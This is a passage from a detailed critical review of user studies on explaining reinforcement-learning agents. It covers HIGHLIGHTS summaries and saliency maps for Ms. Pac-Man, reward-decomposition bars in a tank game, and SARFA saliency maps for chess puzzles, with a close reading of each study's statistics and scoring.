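Suppose Pac-Man is in a quiet corridor and the agent's Q-values are 50 for left and 49 for right. The importance of this moment is the difference between them, which is only 1 because the two directions are about equally good. If a ghost is close by on the right, the Q-values might be 50 and 5, which gives an importance of 45. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each with some of the play before and after it.

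The five most important moments could easily be five similar escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (for diversity) compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. A less important scene, such as Pac-Man reaching a power pill, can then stay in the summary because new escapes are compared with earlier escapes instead.

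Amir and Amir tested the summaries on 40 people in one experiment and 48 in another. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they wanted to play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better one. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. The agents used seven hand-made features of the game instead of a neural network, and neither experiment involved saliency maps.

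The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips in the first experiment, and 3.1 times as high in the second. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV they were 5.2 times as high. Clips from the opening of the game gave the worst results. They were particularly misleading when viewers compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early and viewers mistook this for poor play.

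People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, participants chose correctly far more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV calculates a moment's importance from the agent's Q-values, so if the agent is badly trained, a dangerous moment may score as unimportant and be left out of the summary. Viewers may also give too much weight to striking but rare events. Researchers still use the algorithm as a baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, tested written summaries of agents against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos.

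### Adding maps to the summaries

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined the two approaches. Their team included Ofra Amir, one of the inventors of HIGHLIGHTS. They trained three neural-network agents (DQNs) on *Ms. Pac-Man* with different rewards:

- The regular agent received the ordinary game score.
- The power-pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills.
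- The fear-ghosts agent received the ordinary score and a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play by each agent and selected five moments from each recording. They measured a moment's importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, instead of the gap between the best and worst. The earlier Pac-Man agents had at most four moves to choose from, but the Atari version has nine joystick actions, and two of the three agents hardly ever used some of them. The Q-value of an action that an agent has seldom tried can be arbitrarily low, which makes the gap between the best and worst actions uninformative.

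The new measure also has a drawback. As they note, "left" and "top left" often have the same effect. If both have a Q-value of 50 and every other action has a Q-value of 5, the measure gives an importance of zero, although the choice of direction matters a great deal. The summaries may therefore have missed some critical moments.

The maps came from a selective form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a Q-value among the pixels. The ordinary form had highlighted nearly every object on the screen. The selective form follows only the largest contributor at most of the network's visual layers, so its maps were narrower and centred on the area around Pac-Man. The researchers laid the maps over the video in green. Because the agent decides only once every four frames, they blended each map gradually into the next to reduce flicker, so the frames in between did not correspond to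 any single decision.

Huber and colleagues also checked whether the maps reflected what the network had learned by scrambling its layers one after another. The maps changed, as they should, but they were not sensitive enough to the last layers, which turn visual features into Q-values for particular actions. As a result, the maps were largely the same whichever action they were supposed to explain. They might show a viewer which part of the screen the network used, but not why Pac-Man went left instead of right.

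The study recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They played the game and had to pass a quiz on its rules. The researchers assigned them to four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, one with maps and one without. The other two saw randomly chosen moments, one with maps and one without. The researchers used ten sets of random clips in case one was unusually good or bad. Before the analysis, they removed people who had not watched enough of the videos, five from one task and eleven from the other.

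| Average result | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction when describing agents (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

### Describing what an agent relies on

In the first task, participants watched a summary of each agent, wrote a short description of its strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. The options were Pac-Man, power pills, normal pellets, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers had decided beforehand how to score each object for each agent. For example, participants earned a point for choosing an object that was part of the agent's goal and lost a point for choosing one unrelated to its reward.

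People scored higher when they saw selected clips than when they saw random ones. Without maps, the scores over the three agents were 2.50 with selected clips and 1.50 with random clips (p = 0.008). With maps, they were 2.55 and 0.73 (p = 0.00003). In the groups with maps, a randomly chosen person who saw selected clips would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw random clips about 79 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

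Adding maps to the selected clips made almost no difference to the object score (p = 0.514). Adding them to random clips roughly halved it, from 1.50 to 0.73. The paper gives a p-value of 0.965 for this drop, but the published figures fit one-sided tests for improvement, in which a high p-value doesn't rule out harm. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.07, which is weak evidence that maps made people worse at naming the important objects when the clips were uneventful.

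Maps seemed to help with the written descriptions. An independent coder sorted the statements into 16 groups, and each description gained a point for every correct kind of statement and lost one for every wrong kind. Among people who saw the selected clips, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). That p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18. Huber and colleagues call the result marginally significant and treat it as a lead for further research, and the data hardly support a stronger claim.

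The researchers attribute the gain mainly to statements that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, which people who had seen maps were more likely to write. One participant, for example, thought that the agent was mostly watching what lay just ahead of Pac-Man and on either side. People who hadn't seen maps may have taken Pac-Man's importance for granted, as players do, and not thought of it as a source of information for the network.

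This is doubtful evidence of a better understanding of the agents. The scoring key counted a focus on Pac-Man as correct for all three agents, so that statement didn't distinguish them. Someone who ticked only Pac-Man for every agent would have scored 3 points on the object question without watching any clips, more than any group's average.

The scoring may also be circular. The maps highlighted the area around Pac-Man, and participants who reported this were marked correct, which shows that they read the maps as the researchers did. Their answer would be true of the agent only if its choices depended mainly on that area, and Huber and colleagues do not report testing this by changing the game. They acknowledge that nobody can yet obtain the ground truth about an agent's reasoning. The maps are not decisive evidence either, since the ordinary form of the method had highlighted most of the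 screen.

Maps did not help people recognize what made each agent different. Participants who saw the selected clips were more likely to name the right goals, such as power pills or blue ghosts, and maps did not improve on that. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result when it asked 100 people to pick an agent's goal from four options. With saliency maps, they were right 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

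Huber and colleagues infer from their result that the agents were not paying direct attention to their goals, but this doesn't follow. People may fail to notice something on a map, or fail to see what it implies, even when the agent depends on it. A survey of viewers can't establish whether the power-pill agent's network responds to power pills.

### Choosing the better agent

In the second task, participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They compared all three pairs, and the correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score. As in the earlier study, each correct answer earned a 10-cent bonus. Huber and colleagues regard the task as a measure of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's ability.

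People who saw random clips without maps chose correctly 54 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 45 to 64 per cent), so they may have done no better than chance. Those who saw selected clips without maps chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, or 2.1 times out of three (p = 0.014 for the difference). Among people who had maps, the figures were 71 per cent with selected clips and 65 per cent with random clips, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.180).

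The maps added about one percentage point with the selected clips (p = 0.307) and 11 points with the random clips. The 11-point gain would be useful if real, but its p-value was 0.062 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.12 on a two-sided one. Huber and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the maps hold valuable information for comparing agents, and suggest that people who had good clips had less reason to use the maps.

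The participants' explanations give this reading little support. Most of them justified their answers by how the agent had played. In the description task, fewer than a third of the justifications mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did here. People can use information without mentioning it, but the study's nine tests for a benefit of maps, across both tasks and the satisfaction ratings, produced two p-values below 0.1. We would expect about one by chance if maps had no effect.

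### Why the clips mattered more

The three agents behaved differently near power pills and ghosts but could look much the same in an empty corridor. A saliency map drawn over a corridor scene shows which pixels contributed to the decision to keep moving, but no viewer could work out from it that one agent earns its reward only from power pills. The selected clips were more likely to show the events that set the agents apart, and people could understand those events without special training.

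A saliency map has to be shown with a scene, so every test of these maps also involves choosing which moments to show. Huber and colleagues point out that studies of single decisions often make this choice implicitly, for example by picking scenes that seem meaningful. They suspect that such choices substantially affect what people appear to learn from the explanation. The large differences between the ten clips in the 2018 experiment suggest the same.

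The size of the advantage is uncertain because everyone with the selected clips saw the same five moments for each agent, while the random summaries came in ten versions. If the algorithm happened to pick especially revealing scenes from these recordings, the benefit might be smaller with new recordings. Amir and Amir's earlier results make it unlikely that the whole effect was luck.

### Satisfaction and confidence

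After each task, participants rated statements about the videos on a five-point scale, including whether the videos gave them an idea of the agents' strategies and contained enough detail. After describing agents, participants were more satisfied with the selected clips than with random ones, both without maps (3.63 and 3.17, p = 0.021) and with them (3.52 and 3.12, p = 0.035). After choosing between agents, they again rated the selected clips higher, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.147 and 0.235).

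Maps did not raise satisfaction in any of the four comparisons (p-values from 0.627 to 0.833). In the description task, average satisfaction was slightly lower with maps, so there is no sign that people rated the videos more favourably just because they were coloured.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. Huber and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings and found no interesting differences, except that people who described agents from the selected clips without maps were slightly more confident. This group also worked faster, paused the videos less, and gave the most answers without a proper justification (an average of 0.66, compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group), so their extra confidence may not have come from more careful thought. There is no sign that maps made people more confident or better at judging when they were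 right.

### What people found hard about the maps

Some participants found the highlighting unhelpful. One wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much." Another found the green area too small to see easily. Earlier studies had mostly shown maps as still images, but in this study the highlighting moved while participants were also trying to follow Pac-Man and the ghosts. The researchers had tried to make this easier with narrower maps, smoother changes and a pause button, but concluded that these were not enough.

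Others could see the highlighting but did not know how to interpret it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its map highlighted many areas, because it seemed to be taking more into account. The researchers read the same pattern as a sign that the agent had not yet learned what was important. A participant in the main study wondered whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better than one that concentrated on a small area. The map alone doesn't settle this, because a wide spread may reflect poor training, a complicated situation or the method that produced the map.

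Experience with AI may affect whether maps help. Nineteen participants had taken an AI course or done AI research, and 17 of them remained in the task of choosing between agents. Those who saw maps averaged 2.25 correct choices out of three with random clips and 2.5 with selected clips, while those who saw selected clips without maps averaged 1.6. But each group had only four or five of these people, and Huber and colleagues had not planned the comparison. They suggest that raw heat maps may suit developers looking for faults better than they suit ordinary users, but their data can't confirm this.

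Studies with image classifiers had found weak benefits from maps, and Huber and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the harder task of relating a highlighted area to a long series of decisions. They proposed showing the summary first, letting people ask for a map, and adding a written explanation of how to interpret it. The next study from this work, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the strategy summaries but, citing the 2021 results, replaced the saliency maps with a breakdown of the reward that the agent expects from each action.

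## Does a map help people understand a strategy-game agent, alone or with reward bars?

A saliency map can highlight an object without showing what the agent stands to gain or lose there. Pairing the map with a chart of the kinds of reward the agent expects from each action might help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested maps and these "reward bars", separately and together, on 124 people without training in AI. They published a fuller account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, in 2020.

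The researchers recruited participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of these participants, 31 saw no explanations, 31 saw only maps, 32 saw only reward bars and 30 saw both.

### A game with four targets

Commercial strategy games offer so many actions that viewers can easily miss the decisions researchers want to ask about. Anderson and colleagues therefore wrote a much smaller game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision point it must attack an object in one of them. The objects are enemy or friendly large and small forts, tanks, towns and cities. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or a friend takes damage.

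Once the tank destroys its target, it moves to a new map but keeps its health, so damage from one attack leaves it with less health for the next. A large fort may be worth more points than a small one, but it also does more damage to the tank. A round ends when the tank dies. Participants followed 14 decisions over four rounds.

### Splitting a Q-value into kinds of reward

Instead of lumping all future reward into one Q-value, reward decomposition keeps the kinds of reward separate during training. This game had six: one for damage and one for destruction, for each of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate network learned a Q-value $Q_c(s,a)$ for each kind of reward $c$, and the agent chose the action with the highest sum:

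$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent is choosing between two enemy forts, and only three kinds of reward are at stake.

| | Large fort | Small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 70 | 30 | −40 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −30 | −20 | +10 |
| Total Q-value | 80 | 110 | +30 |

The agent attacks the small fort because its total is higher, 110 against 80. The rows show that the agent gives up 40 points of expected damage for a better chance of destroying its target, a trade-off the totals alone don't show. Reward bars present these numbers in a chart.

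Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed a way to shorten such charts. Their method lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the extra 60 points for destruction exceed the 40 lost on damage, so the list can leave out the friendly fort. Anderson and colleagues' participants had the full chart, with 24 bars for six kinds of reward and four possible attacks.

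Because the agent chooses by adding up these components, the bars show exactly the numbers behind its choice. Those numbers can still be poor forecasts of what will happen. The training method, called SARSA, updated each component after every action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[R_c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')]$$

Here $R_c$ is the reward of kind $c$ just received, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent takes there. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9. To explore, the agent acted at random 90 per cent of the time early in training and 10 per cent by the end. Each component therefore learned to forecast the results of play that included random attacks, some on friends. The random attacks stopped after training, but the forecasts still reflected them.

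Juozapaitis and colleagues describe this problem and propose updating every component using the action with the highest total Q-value instead of the action the agent takes. They prove that, for agents that store their Q-values in a table, the components then converge to the correct values for the best policy.

### Maps made by changing units

The maps in the experiment were a form of perturbation saliency. The program changed one property of one unit at a time and recorded how far a component of the Q-value moved. There were five kinds of change, and each had its own map:

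- removing a tank
- turning a friend into an enemy, or the reverse
- turning a large unit into a small one, or the reverse
- turning a city into a fort, or the reverse
- raising and lowering a unit's health by 30 per cent, and keeping the larger effect.

These changes make more sense to a player than a blurred patch does, and a fort that switches sides could appear in the game. But like the blur-based maps of Atari agents, these maps did not show the direction of the effect.

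Brightness was also hard to compare between maps. The program divided each map by the largest effect it had found for that property and kind of reward in 16,855 games. If changing a unit's health never moved a component by more than 10 points, while switching sides could move it by 200, a 10-point effect would be white, the brightest colour, on the health map and almost black on the friend-or-enemy map. Someone who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the unit's health had mattered more to the forecast at that moment.

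### Predicting first, seeing the explanation afterwards

Each session began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. Then, at each of 14 decision points, participants saw the game map and the score, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. After answering, they saw the agent's attack and, unless they were in the group without explanations, the saliency maps or reward bars for it.

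These participants could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions to make their predictions. This made the test harder and fairer than the 2018 *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment, in which people saw a map for the move they were predicting.

The groups also differed in how much they had to write. After each explanation, the maps group said which map was most important and why. The bars group answered the same question about the bars, and the combined group answered both. The group without explanations had no such question, so any advantage of the other groups may come partly from the extra reflection.

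### Describing how the agent works

After the last decision, participants described the steps in the agent's approach. The researchers awarded 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted some for misconceptions.

The papers don't print the average scores, but the test statistics imply roughly the following differences.

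| Comparison | Approximate difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | 23 points | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 14 points | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 9 points | 0.086 |

The gain from having both explanations is fairly large, although its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 38 points. The evidence for the maps is weaker. The last row compares the two groups that saw maps (maps alone and maps with bars) with the two that didn't (bars alone and no explanation), so half of the comparison concerns the effect of adding maps to bars, not the effect of maps on their own.

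Neither paper reports a test of maps alone against no explanation. According to the 2020 paper's abstract, maps and reward bars were both needed for a significant improvement over no explanation, which implies that neither reached significance alone. But with about 31 people in each group, a difference has to be around 15 points to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

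The published figures are consistent with quite different effects of the maps. Maps alone might add about 9 points and bars alone about 14, with the combination adding the sum of the two. Or maps alone might add nothing and bars alone about 4, with most of the gain coming from seeing both. A test of the interaction between maps and bars would help distinguish these possibilities, but the papers don't report one.

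The scoring may also have favoured the bars. Participants earned 25 points for writing that the agent maximizes its score, which 58 per cent of those with bars did (36 people), compared with 16 per cent of those without (10 people). This difference accounts for about 10 of the 14 points between the two groups. Some participants may have been repeating the tutorial, which had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. The statement is also true of practically any agent trained by reinforcement learning, so it explains little about how this one plays.

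### What people noticed

Eight people noticed what Anderson and colleagues call the agent's "paranoia". The components for damage to friends were often strongly negative even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, yet the trained agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. The researchers traced these negative values to the random attacks during training.

All eight people who mentioned the flaw had seen reward bars. If bars made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so the bars probably revealed the flaw. But 54 of the 62 people with bars didn't mention it. One who did wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it would have to damage its own side. That describes the forecast well, but nobody could have learned from the bars that training was the cause.

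The case also shows that an accurate explanation can mislead. The bars correctly indicated a large expected penalty, but a viewer might wrongly conclude from them that the agent often harms its friends.

The maps group and the combined group may also have had an advantage. Fifteen people observed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, for example by attacking whatever target would let it do the most damage, and ten of them had seen maps. This is weak evidence at best, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if maps made no difference. Anderson and colleagues also picked this observation and three others from a list of 18 because the groups seemed to differ on them, which makes a chance difference more likely.

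### Predicting the next attack

No group predicted the agent consistently well, and accuracy varied widely between the 14 decisions. At four of them, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to help. One of these four had only one enemy on the game map, and nearly everyone chose it. At several other decisions, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from picking a quadrant at random, although people could often have improved on that by ruling out the friendly targets.

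| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% correct without any explanation |
| 6, 9 and 11 | Combined group worst, group without explanations best |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Both groups with bars ahead of both groups without |
| 4, 10 and 12 | Every group at or below 25% |

The maps group was the most accurate of the four groups at five of the 14 decisions, which could be due to chance. If explanations made no difference, each group would come first at three or four decisions on average, and a given group would come first at five or more in about a quarter of experiments. The bars group and the combined group came first at five decisions between them.

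Anderson and colleagues suggested that the combined group did poorly at decisions 6, 9 and 11 because its members had too much information to process. That may be right, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the papers report no significance test for it. With about 30 people in each group, two groups can differ by 20 percentage points at a single decision by chance.

Their examples from decision 6 point to a different problem. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this and gave the low health as the reason. A participant with both explanations wrote that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and chose the wrong target. Yet when the final descriptions were scored, participants earned 12.5 points for saying the agent prefers healthy targets and lost 5 for saying it picks off weak ones.

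The scoring key listed the principles the designers wanted the agent to follow. The agent may generally follow them, but decision 6 shows that they don't determine every choice it makes. A high score therefore shows that a person agreed with the designers about the agent, but doesn't show that the description would predict its behaviour.

The bars seem to have helped people predict decisions 3, 4 and 7, which all involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, but many people expected it to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city, as a human player might. One participant who had seen only maps explained a prediction by writing that "you need to save your territory first". The chart had bars for damaging and destroying forts but none for tanks, so people who had studied it had reason to doubt that the agent would attack one. Even so, only 19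 people predicted decision 4 correctly, 13 of them with bars.

At decisions 10 and 12, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Nobody in the bars group predicted decision 10. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered, but the groups with maps did no better than random guessing on that decision either.

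No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. If earlier maps had taught people a rule they could apply to new situations, we would expect the maps group to increasingly outperform the group without explanations. The large differences in difficulty between decisions could have hidden a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

### How rarely people reasoned from maps

The reasons participants wrote for each prediction help explain why the maps made so little difference. The researchers sorted these reasons by the kind of information people cited. The figures below are averages per person over the 14 decisions.

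| Reason given | No explanation | Maps | Bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of the game | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Agent's earlier actions | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| What the next explanation would show | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

People in the maps group cited the current game about as often as people who had no explanations. They seldom referred to an earlier map or tried to imagine the next one. People with bars imagined the next explanation more than three times as often, typically by reasoning that a certain target would bring the largest reward. The difference among the three groups with explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.00005).

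In the combined group, 91 per cent of these imagined explanations were only about the bars. Only two of the 30 members ever predicted what both the maps and the bars would show. One of them later complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

Reward bars may be easier to apply to a new situation because they are in points. Someone who has seen that destroying a fort is worth about 100 points can apply that to the next fort. A saliency map highlights units in one particular layout, so the viewer has to infer a general rule, such as "health matters more than size", before applying it elsewhere.

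Anderson and colleagues warn that they may have undercounted how often people used the maps. One member of the maps group chose a target because it was "a small enemy fort with relatively lower HP" (health points). The researchers counted this as a reference to the current game, but two of the maps showed size and health, so this person may have learned from the maps what to look for. However, people who saw no explanations often mentioned the same properties.

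The bars group cited the current game significantly less than the others, and thinking about future rewards did not reliably lead to better predictions. The researchers suspect that some people spent too much of their limited time on the bars instead of the game.

### Mental demand

At the end of the session, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. People who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who had seen only maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). Maps alone may have been less demanding partly because people made so little use of them.

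The combined group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. At every decision, showing both maps and bars added more time than maps alone and bars alone added in total.

People who saw both the maps and the bars also felt more rushed than Anderson and colleagues estimated they would if the demands of the two simply added up (p = 0.015). This result is weaker evidence than the timings. The researchers used a paired test, which normally compares two measurements of the same person, but each participant was in only one group. The p-value is also one-sided, and would be about 0.03 on a two-sided test.

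### Differences between the groups

The combined group did not see the same maps as the maps group, which makes the two hard to compare. The maps group had one row of five maps, for the action the agent had chosen, while the combined group had four rows. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this uncontrolled difference. It is unclear whether the combined group gave better descriptions because it had two kinds of explanation or because it had more detailed maps. The extra time and mental demand for this group might also have been much lower with a single row.

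The maps group may have been at a slight disadvantage because fewer of its members were experienced players: 68 per cent had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, compared with 84 per cent of the group without explanations. The researchers considered the groups similar enough not to adjust for this. But experienced players in these two groups tended to write better descriptions, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.44. The imbalance could have lowered the maps group's average score by a few points, which matters because the estimated benefit of maps is about nine points.

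The tutorial may have affected how people read the maps. It described them as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", although the maps measured how much a forecast changed when the program altered a unit, which is not the same as attention. For example, a bright friendly city on the friend-or-enemy map means that the forecast would be very different if the city belonged to the enemy. Someone who reads the map as a gaze might instead conclude that the agent is watching over the city and will defend it. All 61 people with maps heard the same description, so the study can't show how they would have done with a more literal one.

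The researchers also caution that their findings may not apply to more complicated games. Even this small game had 120 maps for a single decision, five for each of 24 bars. They don't know whether more decisions, or more time for each, would have led to better understanding.

### What later studies added

In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues looked back at the results and concluded that bars had helped more than maps with prediction, but that results were highly inconsistent in every group. They came to think that participants also needed a procedure for studying the explanations. In a later experiment with a different game and agent, everyone had the same explanations, but some participants also worked through a fixed series of questions about what should happen, what did happen and why. Those participants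 reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others, and a larger share of their reports were correct. That experiment did not use saliency maps, so it is unknown whether the same questions would make maps more useful.

Other researchers later found clearer benefits from reward bars, though on a task that suits the bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), 127 people watched agents drive on a motorway and 159 watched agents play Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two kinds of reward each agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. Bars significantly improved their answers in both games. For one driving agent with two similar priorities, people with bars were right 44 to 55 per cent of the time, and people without them 18 to 26 per cent.

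The bars show how much of each reward the agent expects, so this task comes close to asking people to read the chart, and the researchers accept that the bars may have suited it too well. They also argue that bars are more faithful to the agent than saliency maps because the agent learns the components during training. The bars are faithful to the agent's choices, which depend on the sum of the components. But the training method updates each component as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues had shown that this can cause serious errors. In one of their tests, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. It had learned to expect both the treasure and some gold, although taking the treasure would end the game.

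Two explanations can work better together than alone, despite the strain on the combined group in 2018. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired reward bars with videos that showed what followed from the agent's chosen action and from its second choice. Among 115 people who had to identify the agents' priorities, those with both explanations were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for bars alone and 42 per cent for videos alone. In a second study, 49 people tried all three versions and again did best with both, but 26 of them ranked the combination last. Amitai and colleagues attribute the low rankings to mental overload, although their participants had far less to take in than those in 2018, with three kinds of reward, two actions to compare and no saliency maps.

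## Do maps help chess players find the right move?

A chess puzzle has one correct move, so researchers can count how many people find it instead of judging their descriptions of the agent. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues gave 40 players puzzles with and without saliency maps. The players' success rate was 16 percentage points higher with the researchers' own kind of map than with no map, and 16 and 32 points lower with two older kinds.

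### Separating the move from the position

Their main example is a position in which White moves a bishop to the square b6, attacking a black rook and the black queen. A white knight guards b6, so White can recapture if Black takes the bishop. Perturbation saliency measures each piece's importance by removing it from the board and having the engine (the chess program) score the available moves again. The bishop move no longer works if the knight is removed. Removing White's queen leaves White much worse off whatever happens next, but the bishop move is still about as good compared with the alternatives.

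Puri and colleagues wanted a map that would mark the knight but not the queen, since the queen has no part in the attack. The older formulas mark the queen because they respond to any large change in the scores. The new method, SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), is based on how the chosen move compares with the others.

It begins with specificity, meaning whether removing a piece hurts the chosen move more than the alternatives. SARFA puts the Q-values of the moves through the softmax function, which gives the chosen move $\hat{a}$ a share of

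$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

It then measures how much this share falls when the piece is removed: $\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$, where $s'$ is the board without the piece.

The share can also fall because some other move has improved. In the example, removing a black pawn on c6 makes it more attractive to move the bishop to b4, although the move to b6 is as good as before. SARFA therefore includes a check on relevance. It leaves out the chosen move, applies the softmax to the rest, and measures how much their shares ($P_{\text{rem}}$) shift. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

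$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

If the other moves keep the same shares, $D$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. The more the shares shift, the closer $K$ gets to 0. The saliency of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose an engine scores three moves 2, 1 and 0, and so chooses the first. Removing piece A lowers the chosen move's score to 0.5 and doesn't change the other two. Removing piece B lowers all three scores by 1.

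| | Piece A | Piece B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after removal | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Chosen move's share (0.67 before) | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| SARFA | 0.53 | 0 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula, on raw scores | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| The same formula, on probabilities | 0.10 | 0 |
| Object saliency | 1.5 | 1 |

For piece A, $\Delta p$ is 0.36 and $K$ is 1, so the saliency is 0.53. For piece B, $\Delta p$ is 0, so the saliency is 0. As with the Breakout agent's logits, Greydanus and colleagues' formula can favour a change that doesn't affect any choice. It ranks B above A when applied to raw scores, but not when applied to probabilities. Object saliency correctly ranks A above B but still gives B two thirds of A's score.

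The relevance check is weaker than its description suggests. Suppose removing piece C raises the third move's value from 0 to 3 and changes nothing else. The chosen move's share falls by 0.42, and the check lowers C's saliency from 0.59 to 0.48, only slightly below A's. If the removal instead raised the second move's value from 1 to 3, C's saliency would be 0.55, which is higher than A's. The penalty is small here because the second move was already the best alternative. By Puri and colleagues' definition, neither change is relevant to the chosen move.

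The softmax also makes the result depend on the unit of the scores. Chess engines usually count in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the scores of 2, 1 and 0 were in pawns, converting them to 200, 100 and 0 centipawns would raise the best move's share to almost 100%, and piece A's saliency would rise from 0.53 to nearly 1.

### What happened to the 40 players

The players were of solid to strong club standard, with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. They attempted 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared without a map or with one of three kinds: SARFA, a map based on Greydanus and colleagues' method, or an object saliency map of the kind Iyer and colleagues had tested on *Ms. Pac-Man*.

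| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' maps | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' maps | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

With SARFA's maps, players solved more puzzles than with no map and took about ten seconds less. With Iyer and colleagues' maps, they solved fewer than half as many as with no map and took 25 seconds longer. The effects were much stronger than in the *Ms. Pac-Man* and tank-game experiments, where maps often made little difference. The chess players must have been paying attention to the maps, since maps they ignored couldn't have made them do worse.

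Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' maps often confused people by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the solution. They give no such reason for the poor result with Iyer and colleagues' maps. In the text, they call these maps "marginally better" than no map, which contradicts the table. Swapped column labels can't explain this, because all the accuracies in the table are at least 15 points apart. The text, the table or both must be wrong, so the 24.60 per cent figure may be unreliable.

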